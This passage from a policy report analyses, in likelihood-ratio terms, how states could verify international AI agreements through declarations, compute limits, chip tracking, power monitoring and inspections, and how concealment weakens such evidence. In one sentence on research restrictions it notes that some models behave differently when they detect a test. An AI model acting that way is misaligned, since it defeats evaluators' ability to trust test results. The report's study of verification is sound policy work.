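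Records made during training could provide stronger evidence. Chips might save occasional snapshots of the weights, and an inspector could then rerun parts of the training on the data the developer says it used and compare the results with the snapshots. A clear mismatch would be rare if the developer's account were true, so it could have a high likelihood ratio. However, somebody has to install the recording equipment beforehand and stop the owner from using other chips, whereas uranium leaves particles without anyone's cooperation.

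### Watching a rival's superintelligence project

Governments may feel they must act before evidence of this quality exists. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would respond to a rival's bid for dominance through superintelligence by sabotaging it. The methods could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter such bids if states maintain it carefully. For this to work, states must be able to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI development.

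In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that many weak signs can be added up. He describes two possible mistakes. In a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, mistakes a national cloud-computing service for a superintelligence project, and sabotages it. In a miss, US spies fail to notice a powerful new model design, and China gets superintelligence first. Chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many American officials and developers in January 2025, partly because it had needed much less computing infrastructure than its US rivals. Progress may also come in sudden bursts and be spread over many laboratories, and spying on it could provoke a conflict.

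David Abecassis makes a related criticism in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. Hendrycks had suggested fully automated AI research as an example of a red line, an activity that would trigger sabotage. Abecassis objects that automation increases gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a state crosses the line, and that the final stage could be too fast for rivals to respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but the argument is circular because rivals would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

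Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. States would be tempted to attack each other's projects anyway, and agreed warnings, inspections and limited first responses would make mistakes less likely. They also say that most projections have automated research taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. They don't think red lines have to be precise, because vague threats have deterred large cyberattacks on the US power grid.

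This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the problem, since rejecting the proposal would not make foreign data centres any easier to understand. But it doesn't show that states could see well enough for the proposal to work. Weak evidence is also particularly dangerous here because of the harm each kind of mistake could do. Suppose a government considers missing a real bid nine times as bad as attacking a harmless project, and that an attack would succeed. It would then do better to attack if the probability of a real bid exceeded 10%. Starting from 5%, eight independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, are enough to reach that threshold, compared with 31 to reach 50%. About nine in ten attacks made just above the threshold would hit harmless projects. If the eight signs shared a cause, the true probability might be hardly more than 5%.

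Hendrycks and Khoja expect better evidence to come from the rival's response to pressure. They argue that if a state protects its project against sabotage and rejects negotiations and demands for transparency despite repeated warnings, others will have ample confirmation that its intentions are hostile. But a state threatened with sabotage has good reason to protect its ordinary data centres too. If 95% of states seeking dominance and 70% of other threatened states would do so, a state seeking dominance is only about 1.4 times as likely to take these precautions. Without the threat, fewer innocent states would take them, so they would be stronger evidence of hostile intent.

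The state under suspicion could also try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how US policymakers could do this to reduce the risk of a preventive war over AI. A show of restraint is evidence only if a government seeking dominance would be less likely to make it than one that is not.

MIRI suggests drawing the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. This limit depends on size rather than purpose, so states could monitor it far more easily, but it would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

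## The view that rules can make evidence diagnostic

So far this report has taken the behaviour of ordinary developers as given, but governments can change it. If a law requires every developer to do something that a violator would rather avoid, lawful developers will almost always do it, so not doing it becomes evidence of a violation. Most proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements depend on this effect, though few mention likelihood ratios.

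### How a duty to declare changes the ratio

Suppose an analyst discovers a large cluster that its owner never announced. Where no rule requires an announcement, many lawful owners keep quiet for commercial reasons, so the probability that a cluster is unannounced might be 0.6 if the work is prohibited and 0.5 if it is civilian. Now suppose a law requires owners to file a declaration, a formal report of their facilities, chips and uses. The table shows two cases, one where lawful owners comply carefully and one where many are careless with the paperwork.

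| | Probability if prohibited | Probability if civilian | Likelihood ratio | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to declare | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 5.9% |
| Duty to declare, careful compliance | 0.60 | 0.02 | 30 | 61% |
| Duty to declare, careless paperwork | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 14% |

If 100 of 2,000 data centres house prohibited work, 60 of those 100 are unannounced in all three rows, because violators behave the same whatever the law requires. The number of unannounced civilian sites falls from 950 to 38 when owners comply carefully, but only to 380 when they are careless.

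A regulator can restore some of the diagnostic value lost to carelessness by writing to the owner of each undeclared cluster and allowing a month to register it. Suppose 95% of careless owners then register, compared with 30% of violators. Of the 440 undeclared clusters in the careless case, 19 civilian and 42 prohibited ones would remain undeclared, so an owner who does not register after the letter is probably a violator (69%).

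A duty to admit inspectors works the same way. In the earlier example, 95% of violators and 80% of innocent owners of a widely used technology would refuse an inspection, a ratio of about 1.2. If a treaty required owners to admit inspectors, and 95% of violators but only 5% of innocent owners still refused, the ratio would be 19. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse. No state has ever used this power (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

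These calculations assume that violators don't adapt. If the law led 90% of them to declare their clusters and lie about the use, an undeclared cluster would have a ratio of only 5. A declaration would also be weak evidence of compliance, lowering the probability of a violation only from 5% to 4.6%. An agreement therefore needs a way to check what happens inside declared sites.

### Banning the act instead of the purpose

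Lawmakers can also make an undeclared cluster an offence in itself. An investigator then has to show only that the cluster exists, is large enough to count and is missing from the register. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) applies this idea to a party that refuses to cooperate with checks. Other parties could presume that it is hiding a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and the agreement could define the refusal as a violation too. Scher suggests something similar for researchers, who would register their plans in advance. Anyone caught doing forbidden work without registering it would have bypassed the process, which Scher calls "itself a flagrant violation".

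This makes cases easier to prove, but it doesn't make the people caught any guiltier of what lawmakers feared. Even with careful compliance, 38 of the 98 undeclared sites in the example house only civilian work. Their owners could fairly be fined for failing to register, but sabotage or a long prison sentence, on the theory that they were building a superintelligence, would be unfair.

In AI policy, this idea mainly takes the form of limits on size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four of them set numerical limits: a "pause button" plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, MIRI's draft agreement, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Most of the limits are in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs during training.

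| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Monitors or licenses training runs above | Monitors or licenses clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| MIRI | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP a second (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP a second (about 1,000 H100s) |

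The limits on clusters support the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a cluster of 16, the largest that MIRI would leave unregistered, would take two years at full rated speed to reach the 10²⁴ operations at which MIRI's ban starts. Anyone planning to break the ban sooner needs more chips, and must either register them or commit a second offence by failing to.

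The proposed compute limits differ by a factor of a thousand, which greatly affects how easily an outsider could notice a breach. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that completing a run of 10²⁷ FLOP within two years would take roughly 20,000 H100s drawing 32 megawatts. Satellites can readily find a single site of that size. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP covers many more potentially dangerous projects, but a violator could break it in the same two years at a site about a thousandth of the size, which is far too small for satellites to recognise.

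Size is also only a stand-in for danger. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computing, so a limit that is adequate today may later permit the systems it was meant to prevent. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that regulators will have to keep lowering their limits. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities by doing more computation when it answers questions, without a new training run. Regulators can thus have excellent evidence that somebody broke the limit and still know little about whether the system is dangerous.

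### Declarations that measurements can contradict

If a developer has declared nothing about a site, inspectors have nothing to compare their measurements with. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. The checkable claims it lists include the properties of a training run, safety tests, the uses of a finished model, and the size and speed of computing resources. Once a developer has made such a claim, an otherwise ambiguous measurement can contradict it.

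Baker and colleagues divide the task into four parts. For declared work, inspectors have to confirm that the models and their outputs came about as the developer claims, and that the models, data and code have the required properties. For undeclared work, they have to confirm that known data centres have no unexplained computing time, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, and the table gives an observation in each that would count against a developer.

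| Layer | Observation that a declaration would make telling |
|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | A chip's own record of its activity doesn't match the declared job |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | The chips exchanged data that the declared job wouldn't produce |
| Sensors such as power meters, combined with reruns of declared work | The site did more computing than its declared jobs add up to, or a rerun gives a different result |
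| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports a project missing from the declaration |
| Interviews with staff | Employees' accounts conflict with the declaration or with one another |
| National intelligence | An informant or intercepted message points to an undeclared site |

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, and think that each could verify compliance on its own if states implemented it fully. Independence is plausible for a power meter and a whistleblower, but less so for the three layers that depend on people, because a workforce loyal enough to produce no whistleblowers is also likely to lie well in interviews. Still, these three layers could start with fairly little preparation, while violators could probably get around the technical ones until researchers solve a long list of problems.

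The value of power readings as evidence depends on what a company has declared. If it has declared that a data centre is for inference only, meaning that the site runs finished models, readings that show training there are strong evidence against it. The same readings would not be suspicious if the company openly trained models. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a test that catches most training runs hidden in declared inference within a day. The best evasion the researchers found still escapes detection after a day about one time in seven, and it needs 93% more computing to train an equally good model. If the test raised a false alarm at 1% of honest sites over the same period, an alarm would be about 86 times as likely at a site using that evasion as at an honest one.

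Power readings are much worse at establishing how much computing a site has done. In tests on Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that in the worst case a power record could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the declared machines' capacity. That figure fell to 5.9% when the verifier could rerun the declared work and other restrictions were imposed. At the earlier site with 72 million chip-hours a month, 5.9% is about 4 million chip-hours, so a verifier with that access and those restrictions could rule out a hidden job that used most of the 22 million unexplained chip-hours, while a verifier with only the power record could not.

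Another approach monitors the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a verifier records the time and a short digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving. If asked later, the operator must show that the declared jobs account for this traffic. Encrypted traffic leaving a data centre is ordinary, but traffic that the operator can't match to any declared job would be hard to explain innocently. The method covers only known sites, not chips elsewhere.

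Scher and Thiergart propose a physical restriction that would be even easier to check. Inspectors would allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry answers to users, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together over them. Every large AI data centre today has fast cables between its chips, so finding them there has a likelihood ratio of 1. Under this rule, a fast cable between two groups would be a violation that an inspector could see.

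Many of the technical methods are years from being ready. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often replace immature technology, because inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Whether this works depends on how much access states will grant.

### Rules about research

A ban on large training runs would leave developers free to look for methods that need less computing power, so MIRI's draft agreement also restricts some AI research. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, without deciding which research a government should ban. Eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at declared organisations and five at declared chips. The other three are meant to keep dangerous models and knowledge from spreading.

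Several of them would give meaning to facts that are unremarkable today:

- Laboratories start experiments all the time without telling a government. If they had to register their plans first, an unregistered experiment would need explaining.
- New training methods are routine at leading laboratories. If inspectors reviewed the code of every large run, a method that nobody had registered would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research to find it.
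- Models improve constantly. If an agreement froze both computing power and algorithms, a sudden improvement would suggest that a developer had broken one of the limits.
- Employees seldom have to vouch for their employer. If at least five from different divisions had to sign a regular statement that no forbidden research was under way, a refusal to sign would be worth investigating.

The third item is weaker than it looks because researchers can't reliably predict how much a given change in data or method will improve a model, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Scher concludes that a surprising score can only show that inspectors should investigate further.

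Research is also harder to detect than chips, and a new idea may fit in a few lines of code. Scher cites researcher Peter Barnett's estimate that developers used less than the equivalent of eight H100s to work out around half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s is half the size of the smallest cluster that MIRI would register, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

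Researchers become easier to notice when they try to use what they have found. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team has to test them at scale. Under a chip agreement, almost all large clusters would have inspectors. Inspections would make it hard to exploit secret research on a declared cluster, but would not help against a project with a large secret cluster.

Researchers themselves are another source of evidence. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable AI, few enough for a government to interview a good share of them. Scher also expects a criminal ban to cut total effort on forbidden research to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. If it is roughly right, a talented group still working in secret on a banned subject would be far more suspicious than the same group is now. But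 AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, and they are easier to copy and harder to find than human experts.

### Counting chips

Chips are the most promising subject for a declaration because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all the most advanced ones, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

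Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers using public information could trace 15.7 million (78%) of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in Epoch AI's data to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

Suppose an investigator finds a batch of chips that nobody can trace. Most untraced chips presumably belong to ordinary businesses, so the probability that a lawful batch is untraceable is about 0.22. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed about 4.5. If a registration law reduced the untraceable share of lawful chips to 2%, the maximum ratio would rise to 50. Even without such a law, governments could presumably do better than public researchers because they can demand sales records.

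*Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, centres on this kind of accounting. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, find existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, the group thinks the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips.

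The group also estimated how much computing power China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement and both sides were competent. According to a reader who quotes the estimate in a comment on the group's follow-up post, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, with 80% confidence, "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". That would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million chips in today's count. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

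The word "unambiguous" is important because the United States might notice that chips were missing but not be able to establish why. Smuggling would be an obvious alternative explanation. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. If 95% of governments with a secret project and 80% of those without one would have chips missing from their records, the likelihood ratio for missing chips would be only about 1.2. An amnesty at the start of an agreement could help. If ordinary businesses registered their smuggled chips without fear of punishment, the chips still missing would be better evidence of a secret project.

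*Plan A* doesn't depend on finding every chip. According to Astral Codex Ten, *Plan A* calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5% of chips would take more than a decade to reach a runaway acceleration of AI progress. If so, the two governments could tolerate some doubt about each other for years. The calculation depends on how fast a small project could improve its algorithms, which nobody knows well.

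### Looking for undeclared sites

A register also helps investigators search for sites that are not on it. The electricity company BC Hydro used the same principle against cannabis growers in British Columbia, who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Lawful customers have meters, so the company could compare the power it sent down each line with the total it billed and investigate the difference. According to Parshall, the company eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

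Large data centres are fairly easy to recognise in satellite images, but Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs heavy cooling equipment but can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A cooling tower is therefore up to 33 times as likely on a data centre as on a commercial building in the smaller group, but at most 2.3 times as likely as on one in the larger group. Below 10 megawatts, data centres increasingly use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels, and become much harder to detect.

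For smaller sites, Parshall suggests looking at electricity use over time. AI clusters that train models run day and night, while most businesses use much less power when they are closed. Declared data centres also run steadily, but investigators know where those are and can exclude them. In a measured sample of buildings that draw more than 50 kilowatts on average, Parshall found that only 0.8% had an almost flat load, meaning that their average use in a typical month was more than 90% of their peak. If 95% of undeclared clusters of this size have such a load, the likelihood ratio is nearly 120.

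Even a sign this strong could point mostly to innocent people, because the prior odds are so low. Suppose that ten of the roughly 492,000 US commercial buildings of this size contain an undeclared cluster. If 0.8% of the others have a flat load, investigators will have almost 4,000 buildings to check, and only about one in 400 will contain a cluster. However, a computer model designed to represent the whole country gives an estimate of only seven or eight ordinary buildings with a flat load, in which case more than half of the flagged buildings would contain a cluster. The measured buildings were a convenience sample, so neither figure is secure, and the choice between them matters more than anything investigators could learn about violators.

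Even 4,000 visits would be feasible, since the US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Parshall finds that a search for hidden clusters would need a similar number in many scenarios, including some where operators try to disguise their electricity use. Deliberate concealment weakens every method in this group.

### What inspectors would learn

Declarations and inspections can reveal much that has nothing to do with violations. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts that states will therefore refuse others access to their AI. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance and ban undeclared ones. To check that a run stayed within its limits, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also show how quickly a country can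 mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

Secrecy of this kind would bring the likelihood ratio for an undeclared cluster back down. Suppose one lawful cluster in ten does classified work that its government refuses to declare, and the owners of 2% of the rest forget to file. The probability that a lawful cluster is undeclared then rises from 0.02 to 0.118, and the ratio falls from 30 to about 5. A declaration rule with a broad exemption for national security would lose most of its value as evidence, and that is the exemption governments are most likely to insist on.

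Better technology may not let states verify compliance without exposing secrets. Daley accepts that satellites and remote sensors can replace some intrusive inspections, but the software that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking reports. For example, a series of simple compliance certificates might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival with better AI could learn from the stored data years later. It may therefore share less, which leaves the other side less certain and more inclined to demand access.

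Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring so that information about compliance can be separated from everything else, and letting the inspected party check what the monitor collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unrelated information in six limited verification tasks. Daley considers it still conjecture that this would work against a hostile state across an entire agreement.

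States also have to agree on how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but no measurement could settle how many were enough. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. AI negotiators might likewise ban only what they can easily check, and the rules would then produce good evidence about the less worrying activities but not the more worrying ones.

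Evidence also has to arrive in time. As Daley points out, an inspector who discovers a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model can report the violation but can't prevent it. For a ban on superintelligence, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 30 during training may be more useful than evidence with a ratio of 1,000 a month afterwards.

### Beyond the reach of a register

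Limits on chips and training runs do little to enforce a ban on a particular use, such as fully autonomous weapons. A general-purpose model trained on a declared cluster, within every limit, might later be used in a drone. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, because states would have to open the devices themselves to inspection.

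Arms controllers have solved a similar problem. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked the same from outside, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned only the SS-20. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts how inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. The treaty gave inspectors access, but the method worked only because the warheads differed physically. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable measurement for AI, and consider current methods of examining a model's internals too immature to provide evidence that experts would generally accept.

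The larger limitation is that these duties bind only states that have agreed to them. An undeclared cluster in any other state still has a ratio of about 1.2, because lawful owners there have no reason to declare anything. Refusing to join is also weak evidence. Daley notes that a country that expects a lasting advantage from its lead in AI has little incentive to accept monitoring, and such a country may not be planning anything the agreement would forbid.

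A government can still impose obligations on companies at home, and business practices can change without a law, as the recent pledges to stop using NDAs show. For foreign projects, IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's cooperation. Such monitoring could reveal clusters that outsiders now miss and give better estimates of their size. But it would not make lawful foreign owners more open, so each newly discovered cluster would be about as ambiguous as the ones analysts already know about.

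## What deception does to the value of a sign

Better monitoring of foreign clusters would be less useful if their owners knew what the analysts were looking for. Owners could then hide some signs and fake others, and the three views differ over how much evidence would remain. If AI activity is almost no evidence of intent, deception can spoil only the occasional good sign, such as the flight tests. Deception is a bigger problem for anyone who adds up weak signs, because one decision to keep quiet can remove a dozen of them at once. Supporters of rules expect the signs that rules create to last, because a violator would have to give up a lot to suppress them.

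### Signals and indices

Much of the work on this problem starts from a distinction that the political scientist Robert Jervis drew in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), describes it as a contrast between signals, which an actor can easily send whatever it intends, and indices, which require too much of the actor or are too much a part of it to fake. Scholars now commonly call them cheap talk and costly signals.

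A government's announcement that its new cluster is for weather forecasting is a signal, because a government with a banned project could announce the same thing. The heat coming off the building is an index, because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat whatever the owner says.

In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) borrowed Jervis's terms but defined them differently. He calls an observable attribute an index if the person can't alter it, as with age, and a signal if the person can, as with education. A degree is therefore a signal for Spence, even though it is expensive. For AI, it is usually more useful to ask how much money or effort it would take to alter a sign, since a determined owner could alter most of them.

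A sign can be very hard to fake and still reveal almost nothing about intent, as is true of a building's heat. An index may also reach the analyst through a signal. A satellite can measure the heat directly, but if the analyst relies on electricity records from a utility that the suspected government owns, that government can alter them.

### Why the costs have to differ

Spence's model shows when a costly sign separates two types of people. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell which is which. It pays 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education, y, and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones only ½, perhaps because they find studying easier.

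Meeting an education requirement of y raises any worker's pay by 1. It costs less productive workers y, so they won't meet it if y is more than 1. It costs more productive workers only y/2, so they will meet it if y is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education makes nobody more productive in this model. If both groups faced the same cost, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

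The value of a sign depends on how much a violator would lose by suppressing it, if it suggests guilt, or by imitating it, if it suggests innocence. Expense alone doesn't make a sign useful. Building a $10 billion data centre, for example, doesn't separate violators from civilian developers, because it costs both about the same.

Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that the cost of a signal doesn't have to fall on honest actors at all. Political scientists distinguish sinking costs, which everyone pays in advance, from tying hands, which costs only those who break their word. Suppose a company deposits $1 billion and forfeits it if inspectors report an undeclared cluster. If inspectors wrongly accuse 1% of honest companies and catch 60% of violators, the deposit costs an honest company $10 million on average and a violator $600 million.

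Yoder finds few signals of this kind that a state could use to show peaceful intentions, and most of the known ones also hurt honest states. For example, a peaceful country that cuts its army becomes more vulnerable to its other neighbours. Honest states therefore tend to send weak signals, which hostile states can copy.

A rising power also has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. In the early 2000s China cooperated with American-led institutions, as either a friendly China or a patient rival would have done. Likewise, if a country that is behind in AI behaves well now, that may be better evidence of its present weakness than of what it would do after catching up.

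### How a known sign loses its value

Suppose 60% of violators and 5% of civilian owners show a certain sign. Its likelihood ratio is 12, so it raises a 5% probability of prohibited work to 39%. Then an official describes the sign in a speech, and violators suppress it until only 10% of them still show it. The ratio falls to 2, and the sign now raises a 5% probability to only 9.5%. The table applies these figures to the earlier example of 2,000 sites, 100 of which house prohibited work.

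| | Violators showing the sign | Civilian sites showing it | Likelihood ratio | Share of flagged sites that are violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before violators learn of it | 60 | 95 | 12 | 39% |
| After violators learn of it | 10 | 95 | 2 | 9.5% |
| After most civilian owners drop it too | 10 | 19 | 10 | 34% |

An analyst who doesn't know the secret has leaked will keep using a ratio of 12 and overestimate the risk at each flagged site fourfold. The number of flagged sites also falls from 155 to 105, which could look like a drop in violations.

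The last row is possible because innocent owners don't want to attract inspectors either. If most of them stop showing the sign, its ratio largely recovers. But the sign now leads investigators to only 10 of the 100 violators, down from 60.

India's nuclear programme shows how visible test preparations can be a poor guide to whether a test will follow. In 1995 US officials worried that India was about to test a nuclear weapon. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, Prime Minister Narasimha Rao had authorised the preparations but was not going to take the final step. India learned from the episode and hid its preparations for the tests of 11 and 13 May 1998, which surprised US intelligence.

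Concealment only partly explains why the United States failed to foresee India's nuclear tests in May 1998. Satellite images could have given a warning if analysts had studied them in time. American officials may also have taught India what to hide. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* cites a New York Times article from that month headlined "U.S. May Have Helped India Hide Its Nuclear Activity". A government that confronts a suspect with its evidence risks losing that kind of evidence in future, but it can't use the evidence to persuade anyone else if it keeps it secret.

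### Which AI signs are costly to suppress

These gradings are rough judgements about a developer that knows outsiders are watching.

| Sign | Cost of suppressing it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use and heat | High, because computing needs power | Amount of computing |
| Chip sales records | High, because other companies hold copies | Number of chips |
| Employees who know about the project | High, and higher for larger projects | Purpose |
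| Flight tests | Fairly high, because the weapon would be less reliable without them | Purpose |
| Fine-tuning data and code | Low | Purpose |
| Research papers, job advertisements and press statements | Very low | Usually little |

Electricity use is hard to hide even on a small scale. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A cluster of just 16 H100s uses about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American households, according to Parshall. Utilities already look for smaller loads. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, and Malaysia's used smart meters to detect 5,133 thefts of electricity between 2021 and 2025.

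Sales records limit how large a secret cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a known owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They think it would be difficult to hide a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents but can't rule it out.

Electricity and sales records are hard to suppress, but they mostly show the size of an AI project. Fine-tuning data is better evidence of intent, but its owner can delete it or refuse to show it. For most physical and digital evidence, then, the signs that remain reliable despite deception reveal little about intent, which is another reason to prefer rules that limit size.

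People are the main exception, since employees may know a project's purpose and an employer can't easily make them forget it. If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting the project in a year, the chance of at least one report is 18% with 20 people and 87% with 200. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and interviews, as a highly feasible check that could be ready within a year.

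Informants can also invent things. In its *Case Study* (2005) of American intelligence on Iraq, a presidential commission found that virtually all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants had come from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Analysts trusted him too much because his stories fitted what they already believed.

Some signs of innocence are hard to fake. A violator can easily publish a few harmless papers, but it can't sell all its computing time to outside customers and use the same time for a banned project. Well-checked billing records could therefore keep their value as evidence even if every violator knew that inspectors would ask for them.

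### What a clean search is worth

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer tells the analyst to ask why a sign is missing. The event may not have happened, it may not normally be observable, someone may be concealing it, or nobody may have looked for it. The likelihood ratio accounts for these possibilities through the probability that a search would have found something.

Suppose a search finds prohibited work 80% of the time when it is there, and never raises a false alarm. A clean result has a probability of 0.2 if the work is prohibited and 1 if it is civilian. The ratio of the two is 0.2, which lowers a 20% probability of prohibited work to 5%. But suppose the 80% comes from tests on owners who weren't trying to hide prohibited work, and the search succeeds only 20% of the time against an owner who has prepared to hide it. The ratio is then 0.8, and the same clean result lowers the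 20% probability only to 17%.

Public tests of AI detection reveal little about owners who are trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, set their lower limit for satellite detection at 10 megawatts because a computer program recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. They acknowledge that the effect of active concealment remains very uncertain.

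Repeating a search helps less if some violators are careless and others are prepared, because most of those missed by the first search are prepared and the second is likely to miss them too. Suppose half of violators are careless and half are prepared, and a search detects 80% of the careless ones and 20% of the prepared ones. One clean search lowers a 20% probability of prohibited work to 11%, and a second, independent one lowers it to 8%. An analyst who assumed an 80% detection rate for all violators would have estimated 1% after both searches. A different method, such as interviews, may lower the probability more than a second search.

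Concealment also weakens the evidence from missing signs more than the evidence from signs that analysts find, so adding up weak signs is a more fragile way to clear somebody than to accuse them. Take five independent signs, each of which 60% of violators and 30% of civilian owners show. Finding all five has a likelihood ratio of 32, and finding none has a ratio of 0.06. Now suppose half of violators disguise themselves so well that they look exactly like civilian owners. Finding all five still has a ratio of 16.5, but finding none has a ratio of 0.53. Finding none then lowers a 5% probability of a violation only to 2.7%, instead of 0.3%.

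### How much inspection a target would take

Parshall's study of the US electricity grid, published in November 2026, estimates how many sites inspectors would need to visit each year for a given chance of finding a covert training run within two years. The inspectors choose sites at random from those that could hold part of the run, and they succeed if they find any part of it. The top three rows are Parshall's estimates for the hardest cases for inspectors, and the other two rows follow from the detection rates.

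| | 90% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits a year, run of 10²⁵ FLOP | 33,000 | 40,000 | 53,000 |
| Visits a year, run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 5,400 | 6,700 | 9,800 |
| Visits a year, run of 10²⁷ FLOP | 620 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 20% becomes, if inspectors find nothing | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.25% |
| Deters a violator whose gain is less than | 9 times the penalty | 19 times the penalty | 99 times the penalty |

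Larger runs take fewer visits to detect because they leave more for inspectors to find. Raising the chance of detection from 95% to 99% takes only a third to a half more visits, but it makes finding nothing count five times as much as evidence against a hidden run. The US workplace-safety agency carries out 30,000 inspections a year. That many visits would be more than enough for the two larger sizes, but not for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, even with a 90% chance of detection.

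The last row comes from a standard argument about deterrence. A rational violator goes ahead only if the probability of being caught is less than

gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

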